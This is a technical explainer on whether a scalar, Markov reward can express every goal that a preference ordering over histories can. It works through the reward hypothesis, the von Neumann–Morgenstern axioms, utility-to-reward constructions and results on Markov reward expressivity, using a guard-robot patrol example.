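# Does a scalar reward signal lose generality compared with richer preference representations?

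## What do "reward", "utility" and "preference" mean in this debate?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by acting, observing what follows and receiving a reward, which is a single number at each step. Its task is to make the total reward as large as possible. The designers of a chess program might give it +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot in a maze might get −1 for every step until it is out. Economists and philosophers usually describe goals by asking which of two outcomes a person prefers, and the answer need not involve a number. The debate is about whether a single-number reward can express every goal that preferences can and, if so, whether that changes anything about learning or safety.

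Much of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. People use "reward" in at least three senses, and the claim that reward loses no generality has at least three meanings. A proof about one combination of sense and meaning can therefore look like a refutation of a claim about another.

### Histories, policies and lotteries

Suppose a robot guards a building with two outside doors. In each of two steps it checks either the north door (N) or the south door (S), so the possible patrols are NN, NS, SN and SS. The owner wants each door checked once, so NS and SN are equally good, and NN and SS are equally bad.

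The robot (the agent) and the building (its environment) interact in a loop. At step i the environment produces an observation oᵢ, and the agent responds with an action aᵢ, which affects what it observes next. The record so far, h = o₁a₁o₂a₂…, is called a history. For the robot, the two letters are enough, because nothing else it observes matters to the owner. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, after any history. "Check N, then S" and "toss a fair coin before each check" are both policies.

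The coin-tossing robot has a one-in-four chance of following each patrol, so its policy does not determine a single history. A probability distribution over histories is called a lottery, and Δ(H) is the usual symbol for the set of all lotteries over the finite histories H. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* how to derive a lottery from a policy π. An environment e specifies the probability of each observation after each history. The probability of a history is found by multiplying together the probabilities that e gives to its observations and π gives to its actions at each step. The probabilities of all histories of length n make up the lottery Dₙ^π. The same policy generally yields a different lottery in a different building.

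A preference relation compares lotteries directly. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B that it is strictly better, and A ~ B that the two are equally good. The owner ranks the four patrols NS ~ SN ≻ NN ~ SS. A utility function u assigns each history a number so that the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. If the good patrols get 1 and the bad ones 0, the coin-tossing policy has an expected utility of ½, which fits an owner who only wants the best chance of a good patrol. Not every preference relation has a utility function, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem gives the exact conditions under which one exists.

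Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to a preference. They borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating the numbers as syntax and the preferences as the source of their meaning. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding any constant to it, leaves every comparison unchanged. An owner who scores good patrols at 40 and bad ones at −3 has the same preferences as one who scores them at 1 and 0.

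Adding the same constant to every per-step reward can change which behavior is best, because longer runs collect the constant more times. In the maze task, adding 1 raises each step's reward to zero, so the robot no longer has any reason to leave.

### From whole histories to single steps

Utility belongs to a history as a whole, while reward belongs to one step of it. A reward function r assigns a number rᵢ to step i, and the return adds these up:

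G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even when the interaction never ends. Discounting also favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops after any given step. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary from step to step, so one formula covers ordinary discounting, tasks that end, and tasks that run forever without discounting.

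Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, theorists compare policies by their expected return, which they call the value of the policy, V^π.

Most of the theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent observes a state s, and the probability of the next state s′ depends only on the current state and action, written p(s′ | s, a). The reward is usually Markov too, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. These are assumptions about what the designer puts into the state, not about the world, because, as Murphy notes, one can always enlarge the state until it contains the entire past. This is called state augmentation, and a fair number of the disputes over what reward can express depend on whether it is allowed.

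### The reward hypothesis

The debate centres on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the claim to 2004, and the wording also appears in the standard textbook that Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto. Conference slides by Bowling and colleagues credit the sentence to both Sutton and Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher. Abel and Herrmann's 2025 university lecture, *Reinforcement Learning*, cites Sutton (2004) and Littman (2017) for it.

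Bowling and colleagues connect Sutton's hypothesis to John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, fully solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence, which is why the hypothesis matters to the field. The later "reward is enough" hypothesis is a separate claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Some researchers are uneasy about how readily their colleagues accept Sutton's hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among three assumptions, which they call dogmas, that have conditioned modern research.

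Several words in the sentence restrict the claim. "Scalar" rules out a list of numbers, such as one for safety and one for speed. "Cumulative sum" fixes how rewards combine over time, and "expected value" fixes how they combine over chance. "Received" leaves open where the number comes from. "Well thought of" is the vaguest phrase, and most of the argument depends on how one interprets it. Bowling and colleagues take it to require that, for any preference relation over lotteries of histories, some reward function r and discount γ rank policies exactly as the preferences do.

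Sutton's sentence does not include the word "Markov", but many of his critics and defenders add it. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* takes the hypothesis to be about scalar, Markovian reward and presents three classes of task that no such reward can express. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a preference relation must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without calling it true or false. The two results are compatible, because if no Markov reward can express a task, either its preferences fail at least one of those conditions or the task is specified in a way the assumptions don't allow.

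### Three things called reward

In a standard MDP, reward is a number that arrives in the agent's input. The environment sends it after each step, and the probability of each value depends on the state, the action and the next state. The agent learns the reward only for steps it has taken. For example, the guard robot's owner might press a key after each check, and the robot would read the number on a dedicated input. That input is a reward channel, and the numbers passing through it are the reward signal. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent, also has such an input. Theorists conventionally treat the reward computation as outside the agent, even if the circuit that performs it is inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

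Reward can also be a function that the agent computes for itself. Murphy opens with a diagram of such an agent, which produces its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its internal goal. A guard robot built this way would store the owner's rule and apply it to its own patrol log, so no one would need to send it rewards. It could also apply the rule to imagined patrols and compare plans before carrying any of them out. A robot that only received a reward signal would have to learn to predict the signal before it could do this.

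Then there is reward that only the training algorithm uses. A modern policy has adjustable parameters θ, and a learning algorithm 𝒜 updates them as experience comes in. In Murphy's notation, with z for the agent's internal state, the update is

θₜ = 𝒜(θₜ₋₁, aₜ, zₜ, rₜ).

The policy is π(z; θ). The reward r is an input to 𝒜 but need not be an input to π. The owner could score practice patrols in a workshop, let the algorithm adjust θ, and then install the robot with θ frozen and no reward channel. The scores would have shaped the robot's behaviour without the robot perceiving them. The equation does not determine whether the finished robot contains anything that represents the scores or steers towards them.

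Murphy's first chapter uses the same word for all of these arrangements within a few pages, which suggests how easily a discussion can shift between them. Bowling and colleagues draw a different distinction, based on whose observations determine the reward. In their terms, a goal is subjective if the reward is present in the agent's observations or the agent can work it out from them. A goal is objective if an outside observer, such as the designer, supplies an additional signal. Suppose the robot's sensors can't tell whether a lock has engaged but the owner can see it on a camera. A reward based on the lock then carries information that the robot could not have computed, however good its stored rule. If the robot sees everything relevant, the keypad gives it no information about the patrol that it couldn't get from a stored copy of the owner's rule.

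### Three meanings of "no loss of generality"

The strongest version of the claim is that reward reproduces the whole preference ordering. For every pair of lotteries A and B over histories, A ≽ B holds exactly when A's expected return is at least as high as B's. This condition does not refer to an environment. Bowling and colleagues deliberately define goals at this level. For them, a goal specifies which histories are desirable, and the environment only limits which lotteries over those histories an agent can bring about.

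A weaker version fixes one environment and requires only that reward rank the policies there as the preferences do. This requires deriving preferences over policies from preferences over lotteries, and the right way to do this is not obvious for interactions with no fixed end. Bowling and colleagues count π₁ as at least as good as π₂ if, beyond some length N, the lottery from π₁ is always at least as good as the lottery from π₂. As Abel and Ho point out, this lets the comparison swing back and forth for a long time provided that it eventually settles, and other definitions are possible. Under Bowling and colleagues' definition, two policies with identical lotteries count as equally good, even if they would act differently in some situation that neither ever reaches.

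The maze shows how these two versions can differ. Suppose the designer wants the robot out quickly and, above all, undamaged. If the run ends only at the exit, a reward of −1 per step ranks the policies correctly. But if the maze also has a pit that ends the run, a robot that falls in on step 2 gets a return of −2, which is higher than the −10 for a robot that walks out safely on step 10. The reward function was adequate for the first maze, but it never matched the designer's preferences over histories in general.

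The least demanding version asks only that the desired policy come out as optimal. Two reward functions can agree on that and disagree about everything below it. Take a maze with three routes and compare a reward of −1 per step, undiscounted, with a single +1 on the step that leaves the maze, discounted at γ = 0.9:

| Route | Expected return, −1 per step | Expected return, +1 on leaving |
|---|---|---|
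| Out on step 3 for certain | −3 | 0.81 |
| Out on step 10 for certain | −10 | 0.39 |
| Even odds of step 1 or step 100 | −50.5 | 0.50 |

Both rewards rank the three-step route highest. If that route is blocked, or the agent fails to discover it in training, the per-step penalty favours the guaranteed ten-step route, while the discounted prize favours the gamble.

The optimality version is easy to satisfy for a single policy with no randomness. If the reward can depend on everything the policy depends on, then a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise, makes the policy optimal by construction. But this is of little use, because whoever writes that reward must already know what the agent should do in every situation. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour for much the same reason: the only computation left is to execute the policy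 that defines the goal or restate it in another form.

Abel and Ho describe one intermediate standard, from earlier work by Abel and others, in which the designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses that division if every acceptable policy has a strictly higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. The order of policies within each group doesn't matter. The guard robot's owner divides policies this way, accepting both "N, then S" and "S, then N" but not a policy that always checks the same door twice.

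## How is a consistent preference ordering turned into a scalar reward?

The conversion first represents the preferences with a utility function that scores whole histories, then splits each score into per-step rewards. The splitting is simple arithmetic. Nearly all of the assumptions are needed to construct the utility function, and how strong they have to be depends on what "consistent" means.

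### From a ranking to numbers

At its weakest, a consistent preference relation is complete, so it ranks every pair of outcomes, and transitive, so whatever beats x also beats everything that x beats. If the outcomes are countable, meaning that one can list them as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, this is already enough for a numerical score. Let

u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which x ≻ xₙ.

If x is strictly better than y, x beats everything that y beats and also y itself, so x has the higher score. Tied outcomes beat the same outcomes, so they have the same score. The sum never exceeds 1, so the construction works even if the list is infinite.

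Finite histories are countable because one can list those of length one, then those of length two, and so on. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this remains true when the states and actions are countably infinite. *Numerical representation of intransitive preferences on a countable set* (1983) proves a weaker result for countable sets that does not require transitivity. If a strict preference has no cycles, outcomes can be scored so that the preferred one always gets the higher number, although a higher number need not imply a preference.

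Uncountable sets, such as the points on a line, need a further condition. The economist Gerard Debreu's theorems of the 1950s are the classic treatment. *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions* (Varma, 1989) states the condition as the existence of a countable set of outcomes that is dense in the ordering. Roughly, this means that whenever x ≻ y, a member of that set lies between them or ties with one of them. A lexicographic preference over two continuous quantities does not meet this condition.

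Scores of this kind record only the order. Suppose a jeweller uses the same guard robot but keeps a safe behind the south door, and so ranks the patrols NS ~ SN ≻ SS ≻ NN. The scores 1, 0.3 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 1, 0.9 and 0. Suppose the robot then has to choose between a guaranteed SS and a coin toss between NS and NN. The coin toss has an average score of 0.5, which is higher than the score for SS in the first set but lower than in the second. The ranking of patrols doesn't settle which choice the jeweller would want, so the preferences have to cover lotteries as well.

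### The four axioms

Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that runs lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, identified four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The jeweller must be able to compare a certain SS with the coin toss, and may call them equally good, but can't have no view. Many philosophers and economists dispute this requirement.
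- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If NS is at least as good as SS, and SS is at least as good as NN, then NS is at least as good as NN.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. If the jeweller prefers NS to SS, a 10% risk that the robot breaks down and does NN whatever the plan can't reverse that preference.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p between 0 and 1. Some odds of NS against NN must be exactly as good as a certain SS.

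Independence is the least obvious of these. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it landed so that C happens, the choice between A and B makes no difference. Otherwise, the choice is between A and B alone, so the possibility of C gives no reason to change which one is preferred.

By the vNM theorem, a preference relation over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The usual proof constructs u from the probabilities at which the jeweller is indifferent between two options. The jeweller's best patrols get a utility of 1 and the worst get 0. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the jeweller is indifferent between a certain SS and a lottery that gives NS with probability p and NN otherwise.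 If p is 0.3, then u(SS) = 0.3, and the jeweller should take the coin toss. If a set of outcomes has no best or worst member, any two that are not equally preferred can serve as the reference points, because the same method works for outcomes outside their range. For example, if the jeweller is indifferent between the reference outcome worth 1 and a lottery that gives a better outcome x with probability p and the reference outcome worth 0 otherwise, then u(x) = 1/p.

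This utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that any other function v whose expectation represents the same preferences has the form v = αu + β, with α greater than 0. Squaring the jeweller's utilities to get 1, 0.09 and 0 keeps the patrols in the same order, but it ranks a 20% chance of NS (otherwise NN) above a certain SS, although the jeweller prefers SS. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are fixed, so SS lies 30% of the way from NN to NS on any scale that represents these preferences.

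### From utility to reward

Bowling and colleagues then define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings. Let t be one step (an observation and an action), h the history before it, and h·t the history with t added to the end. The reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

Let h₀ be the empty history and hₙ the history after n steps. Without discounting, the return is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = [u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀).

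Every intermediate utility appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the return is the final utility minus u(h₀). The expected return of any lottery is therefore its expected utility minus u(h₀). Since u(h₀) is the same whatever the agent does, expected return ranks all lotteries in the same order as the preference.

For the guard robot's original owner, NS and SN have a utility of 1, and NN and SS have a utility of 0. The owner has expressed no preferences about unfinished patrols, so we can set u to 0 for the empty history and after a single check. The first check then earns a reward of 0, and the second earns 1 at the other door and 0 at the same door. If the owner gives a half-finished patrol a utility of ½, the first check earns ½ and the second earns ½ at the other door and −½ at the same door, so completed patrols still total 1 or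 0. For the jeweller, if unfinished patrols again have a utility of 0, a second check at the south door earns 1 after N and 0.3 after S.

The utilities of unfinished histories do matter if the interaction can end early. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions over histories, which requires assigning utilities to unfinished ones. In one of its examples, an agent chooses at each step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, and choosing 2 carries a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always choosing 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing 2 has a value of ⅔. This calculation values a history that stops by the reward the agent had collected by then. A designer who considers stopping bad or good in itself would need different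 utilities for unfinished histories, and therefore different rewards.

If the discount factor γ is fixed at some value above 0, the designer divides each change in utility by the discount that has built up by that step:

rᵢ = [u(hᵢ) − u(hᵢ₋₁)] / γⁱ⁻¹.

The return multiplies rᵢ by γⁱ⁻¹, which cancels the division, and the sum telescopes as before. At γ = 0.9, the guard robot's reward for a correct second check becomes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, which discounting reduces to 1. Without the division, a history whose utility rose by 1 on the first step and fell by 1 on the second would have a return of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, even though its utility did not change overall.

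The drawback is that late rewards become very large. At γ = 0.99, the division multiplies a change in utility by about 2.7 at step 100 and by about 23,000 at step 1,000. Unless the changes in utility shrink fast enough to compensate, the rewards have no upper limit.

### Patrols that never end

The theorem covers lotteries over finite histories, and in Bowling and colleagues' version each lottery involves only finitely many histories. A robot that patrols forever produces an infinite history, and there are uncountably many infinite histories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the vNM theorem then needs another axiom, the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a lottery that is certain to produce an outcome at least as good as M must itself be at least as good as M, and likewise for "at most as good".

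One can also try to define the utility of an infinite history as the limit of the utilities of its opening stretches, but the limit may not exist. Suppose the owner cares only about which door the robot checked most recently, with a utility of 1 for N and 0 for S. If the robot alternates, the utility goes 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onward, it always does at least as well. A robot that alternates starting with N and one that alternates starting with S are therefore incomparable, since each is ahead at every other step. The telescoping reward also leaves them incomparable, because its undiscounted return up to step n equals the utility at step n for every n.

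Some goals about infinite histories have no matching return. Suppose a never-ending patrol is good if the robot checks the north door infinitely often and bad otherwise, with all good patrols tied and all bad ones tied. Assume that some reward gives good patrols a return of 1 and bad ones a return of 0. The robot checks the north door until its running total exceeds ⅔, which must happen eventually because checking that door forever would be good. It then checks the south door until the total drops below ⅓, which must also happen because checking that door forever would be bad. If the robot repeats this cycle forever, it checks the north door infinitely often, so the patrol is good, but the running total never settles at 1. So no such reward exists, even if it can depend on the entire history, and with or without discounting. The same argument works for any other pair of returns.

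Whether this goal is achieved depends on a tail event, which no finite part of the history can settle. Wyeth and Hutter remark that optimal policies for bringing about tail events are commonly undefined, so they work with continuous utility functions and prove that an optimal policy exists for them. Continuity here means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility, which is different from continuity in probabilities. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the robot may replace a worn lock once, and the owner assigns a utility of 1 − 1/n to replacing it at step n and 0 to never replacing it. A single reward at the moment of replacement can express this utility, but no policy is optimal, because waiting one more step is always an improvement and waiting forever gives the lowest utility.

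Bounded rewards with a fixed discount factor below 1 always produce a continuous return. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 1,000 can add at most about 0.004 to a return that can reach 100. An owner who cares about step 2,000 as much as step 2 therefore has to allow very large rewards or change the discounting.

Unbounded utility can leave an agent that is uncertain about its environment with no basis for choosing between policies. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that spreads its belief over hypotheses that include every computable function, and proves that if its utility function is unbounded, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The proof needs some further assumptions, which de Blanc describes as plausible with perhaps one exception.

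### What someone must already know

For finite histories, the four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward, and Bowling and colleagues say that the reward hypothesis holds trivially in this form. They also point out that the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so the agent generally can't compute it from its latest observation. A bounded agent or a bounded outside observer may be unable to compute it at all, because either would need a complete memory of the history.

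The guard robot needs very little memory because the owner's goal happens to make the reward for the second check depend only on where the first one was. But the axioms allow any ranking of the histories, and over 40 checks there are 2⁴⁰ possible patrols, about 1.1 trillion. An owner with no simple rule for scoring them would have to answer a break-even question for each one. Bowling and colleagues have to add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

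The construction also does not help an owner who is unsure what to want. To set the right reward at a given step, someone has to know the utility of the history before and after that step, and anyone who knows this already has the utility function. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, but not that the reward a designer wrote down is suitable.

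### Is the result trivial?

A much quicker way to make the reward hypothesis true is to reward the agent for following a chosen policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version gives +1 for each action that agrees with π*, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and −1 for any other action. If π* is "always check the north door", that patrol becomes optimal even though the owner considers it bad. The method works less well for randomised policies, because a reward that makes a coin toss between the north and south doors optimal must also make checking each door optimal on its own.

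An early draft of *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gives a more general version that covers agents with memory. For any agent A, it defines a utility function that is 1 if every action in the history is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. A maximiser of this utility behaves exactly as A does. Every agent, even a robot that spins on the spot, is therefore equivalent to a maximiser of some utility over its interaction history.

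Such a robot is a utility maximiser in the sense that its actions have the highest expected utility under some function. But the robot doesn't use this function to choose its actions. Evaluating the function requires first finding out what A would do, then assigning that action a value of 1. So saying only that an agent maximises some utility function over histories rules out no behaviour. Concluding that an advanced agent will seek power or resist changes to its goals requires an assumption about which utility function it has.

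Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reply that a preference relation does more than pick out a best policy, because it also compares any two behaviours. The guard robot shows how much that adds. Let π* be "N on the first step, S on the second", which the owner would be happy with, and compare the reward it generates with the one built from changes in utility:

| Patrol | Owner's utility | Rewards from changes in utility | Return | Rewards for following π* | Return |
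|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | +1, +1 | 2 |
| SN | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| NN | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| SS | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, +1 | 0 |

Both rewards make NS optimal, but the policy-following reward ranks SN last, below two patrols that the owner considers worse. If the robot has to start at the south door in a new building, the utility-based reward leads it to check the north door next, as the owner would want, while the policy-following reward leads it to check the south door twice. The designer could prevent this by extending π* with the instruction "after S, check N", but would then have to work out the right action even for situations the policy was never supposed to reach. With a utility function over histories, the agent works out those actions itself.

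The theorem also rules out some preferences, provided they are fixed before anyone looks at the agent's behaviour. Suppose the owner likes NS and SN equally but would rather the robot toss a coin between them, so that a burglar can't predict the route. This breaks independence, which requires a coin toss between two equally good patrols to be exactly as good as either. No reward on these histories can express the preference, however much memory it has, because the coin toss's expected return is the average of the two patrols' returns and can't be higher than both. The owner can get around this by adding break-ins to the history and giving them a low utility. The coin toss is then better because it makes break-ins less likely. This repair is sensible, but with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one can explain away any apparent violation, and the theorem becomes trivial again.

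So the informative claims limit what a history may contain, or what the utility or reward may depend on. Reinforcement learning usually requires the reward to depend only on the latest step. The guard robot's owner has preferences that satisfy all four vNM axioms, but a reward of this kind can't represent them unless the state includes which door the robot checked first.

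## When can the reward depend only on the latest step?

Suppose the guard robot's reward for a step depends only on which door it checks in that step. The designer then has two numbers to choose, r(N) and r(S). The owner prefers NS to NN. These patrols differ only in the second check, so r(S) must be higher than r(N). But the owner also prefers SN to SS, so by the same reasoning r(N) must be higher than r(S), and no two numbers satisfy both conditions.

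Discounting does not help. A discount factor that depends on the step number multiplies the second reward by the same amount in every patrol. One that depends on the door multiplies it by γ(N) after a north check and by γ(S) after a south check, so the conditions become

γ(N)[r(S) − r(N)] > 0 and γ(S)[r(N) − r(S)] > 0.

These two conditions still contradict each other, because discount factors are never negative. Using separate reward scales for the first and second checks doesn't remove the contradiction, because both conditions concern the second check.

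One bit of memory is enough to fix this. Let the bit be 0 until the robot checks the south door and 1 from then on, and let the reward depend on the bit as well as the door:

| Bit before the check | Reward for N | Reward for S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

Without discounting, NS earns 0 + 1 and SN earns 1 + 0, while NN earns 0 + 0 and SS earns 1 − 1. The good patrols each total 1 and the bad ones each total 0, as the owner wants. This reward is Markov if the state includes the bit and non-Markov if it doesn't, although the owner's goal is the same in both cases.

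### Tasks that no Markov reward fits

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked how far the problem extends. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximises whatever reward she writes. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and Alice has to take the states as given and write a Markov reward. She can describe her task in any of three ways:

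- A set of acceptable policies, each of them a fixed choice of action in each state. Besides the loose criterion from before, that every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, there is a strict criterion, under which the acceptable policies must also tie for the highest value.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice could use this to ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

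For each kind of task, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. Abel and Ho's informal restatement is too strong, because it reads as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with a single state, a policy is a choice of action, so a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set.

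The proof uses two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the ones that take each action in exactly one state. If the states are "first check" and "second check" and the actions are N and S, this is the guard robot's task. With a fixed discount factor, the returns of NS and SN have the same sum as the returns of NN and SS, because each pair of patrols contains one N and one S at each check. So if NS and SN tie for best, NN and SS must tie with them. This is the "entailment" counterexample, in which making some policies optimal makes others optimal too. Abel and colleagues add that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities avoids this problem.

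Some tasks meet the loose criterion but not the strict one. Suppose an owner wants at least one north check, so NN, NS and SN are acceptable and SS is not. A reward of 1 for N and 0 for S gives these patrols returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which meets the loose criterion. No Markov reward meets the strict one, because any that gave the three acceptable patrols the same return would give SS that return too.

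Their proofs also contain a general test. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering the value at any step. If a reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, then a path that starts from an acceptable policy passes only through acceptable policies. So any two acceptable policies must be connected by single changes that stay within the acceptable set. The guard robot's task fails this test because changing one check of NS produces NN or SS, which are both unacceptable. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid also fails, because its four acceptable policies differ from one another in every cell.

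The "steady state" counterexample has a different cause. Suppose a robot that stays at the front desk never enters the basement. The owner accepts the policy "stay at the desk, and if you are ever in the basement, turn on the light" but rejects the same policy with the light left off. Both policies produce the same history, so they have the same return under any reward, even one that depends on earlier steps. The owner could distinguish them by starting some runs in the basement.

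### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. The environment determines each policy's visit counts, so the rewards are the only unknowns. Each requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and the algorithm uses linear programming to search for the rewards that satisfy these inequalities by the largest margin. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm only needs to compare them with the unacceptable policies that are one change away.

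The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the task description, although a complete ordering of policies can itself be enormous. This running time also requires that rewards can take any value. If they must all be 0 or 1, deciding whether a suitable reward exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest running the algorithm to check whether the state contains enough information for the task.

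A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, as with the maze and the pit. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a reward that expresses it in each of two environments, but no single reward that expresses it in both. In their example, the agent should take action 1 in state A and action 2 in state B. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so the task is to get to A and stay there, and a reward for being in A expresses it. In the other environment, the effects are reversed, so the reward has to be for being in B. The example allows only rewards that depend on the state alone. Rewarding the prescribed actions would work in both environments, though Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that depend on actions.

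They ran the algorithm on small random environments to find out how common inexpressible tasks are. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually with two policies per set. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could not express all 200 sets. The share it could express was higher under the loose criterion, and it fell as the sets grew and as the policies in them became less alike. They conclude that inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived cases.

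These shares are weak evidence about the tasks that people actually set, though, because they come from random sets of policies. Four states and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 policies, and each differs from only 8 of the other 80 in just one state. Two policies drawn at random therefore have a one-in-ten chance of passing the test of single changes. Few designers would want exactly two unrelated policies and nothing similar to either.

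Another experiment used a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The acceptable set contained two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning method quickly found one of them when given a reward the algorithm had designed for this set. It settled on slightly different behaviour when given the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. A Markov reward for the cautious task therefore existed, but most designers would have written a different one.

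### What the preferences have to look like

To determine which goals in general have a Markov reward, we need more than counterexamples. We need conditions on the preferences themselves, in addition to the four vNM axioms. Silviu Pitis proposed a set of such conditions in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They lead to a discount factor that varies with the state and action and may exceed 1. A factor above 1 means that taking a step makes whatever follows matter more. As Bowling and colleagues summarise the case for a varying factor, a fixed one can't capture every preference we might consider rational. Pitis left open whether the classic proofs that learning algorithms converge still hold in this setting.

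Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach an equivalent result with a single extra axiom, which they call memorylessness. Suppose an agent is in some state and compares two lotteries, L and M, over what happens next. The comparison must come out the same whatever trajectory τ brought the agent there:

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

The guard robot's owner violates this condition if the state doesn't record the first check, because the owner wants the robot to check S after N, and N after S.

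The formula for utility follows quickly. Take a single step t. By memorylessness, putting t in front of every lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. By the vNM theorem, two utility functions for the same ranking differ only by a positive affine transformation. So there must be a number r(t) and a positive number m(t) such that

u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and m(t) multiplies the value of everything after it.

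Multiplying the value of what follows each step is more general than adding up rewards. Suppose one step earns 1 and has a multiplier of 0.1, while another earns 0 and has a multiplier of 1. The next choice is between options worth 10 and 9. Taking the higher-reward step and then the better option is worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, but taking the lower-reward step and then the worse option is worth 9. A stronger axiom, additivity, rules this out by forcing every multiplier to be 1, which makes utility a sum of rewards. The agent can then optimise each part of a trajectory without considering the others.

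Some goals are simpler still because only the final state matters, not the route to it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example and gymnastics as a counterexample. For these goals, each state has a number, and utility is the final state's number minus the initial state's. A reward equal to the change in utility at each step is therefore Markov.

Bowling and colleagues cover both discounted and undiscounted goals with their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The idea is that putting a step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the gap between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on A or B:

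u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

An axiom about preferences can't refer to utilities, so they move the negative terms across and divide by 1 + γ(t). Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, and the axiom requires the two lotteries to be equally good:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

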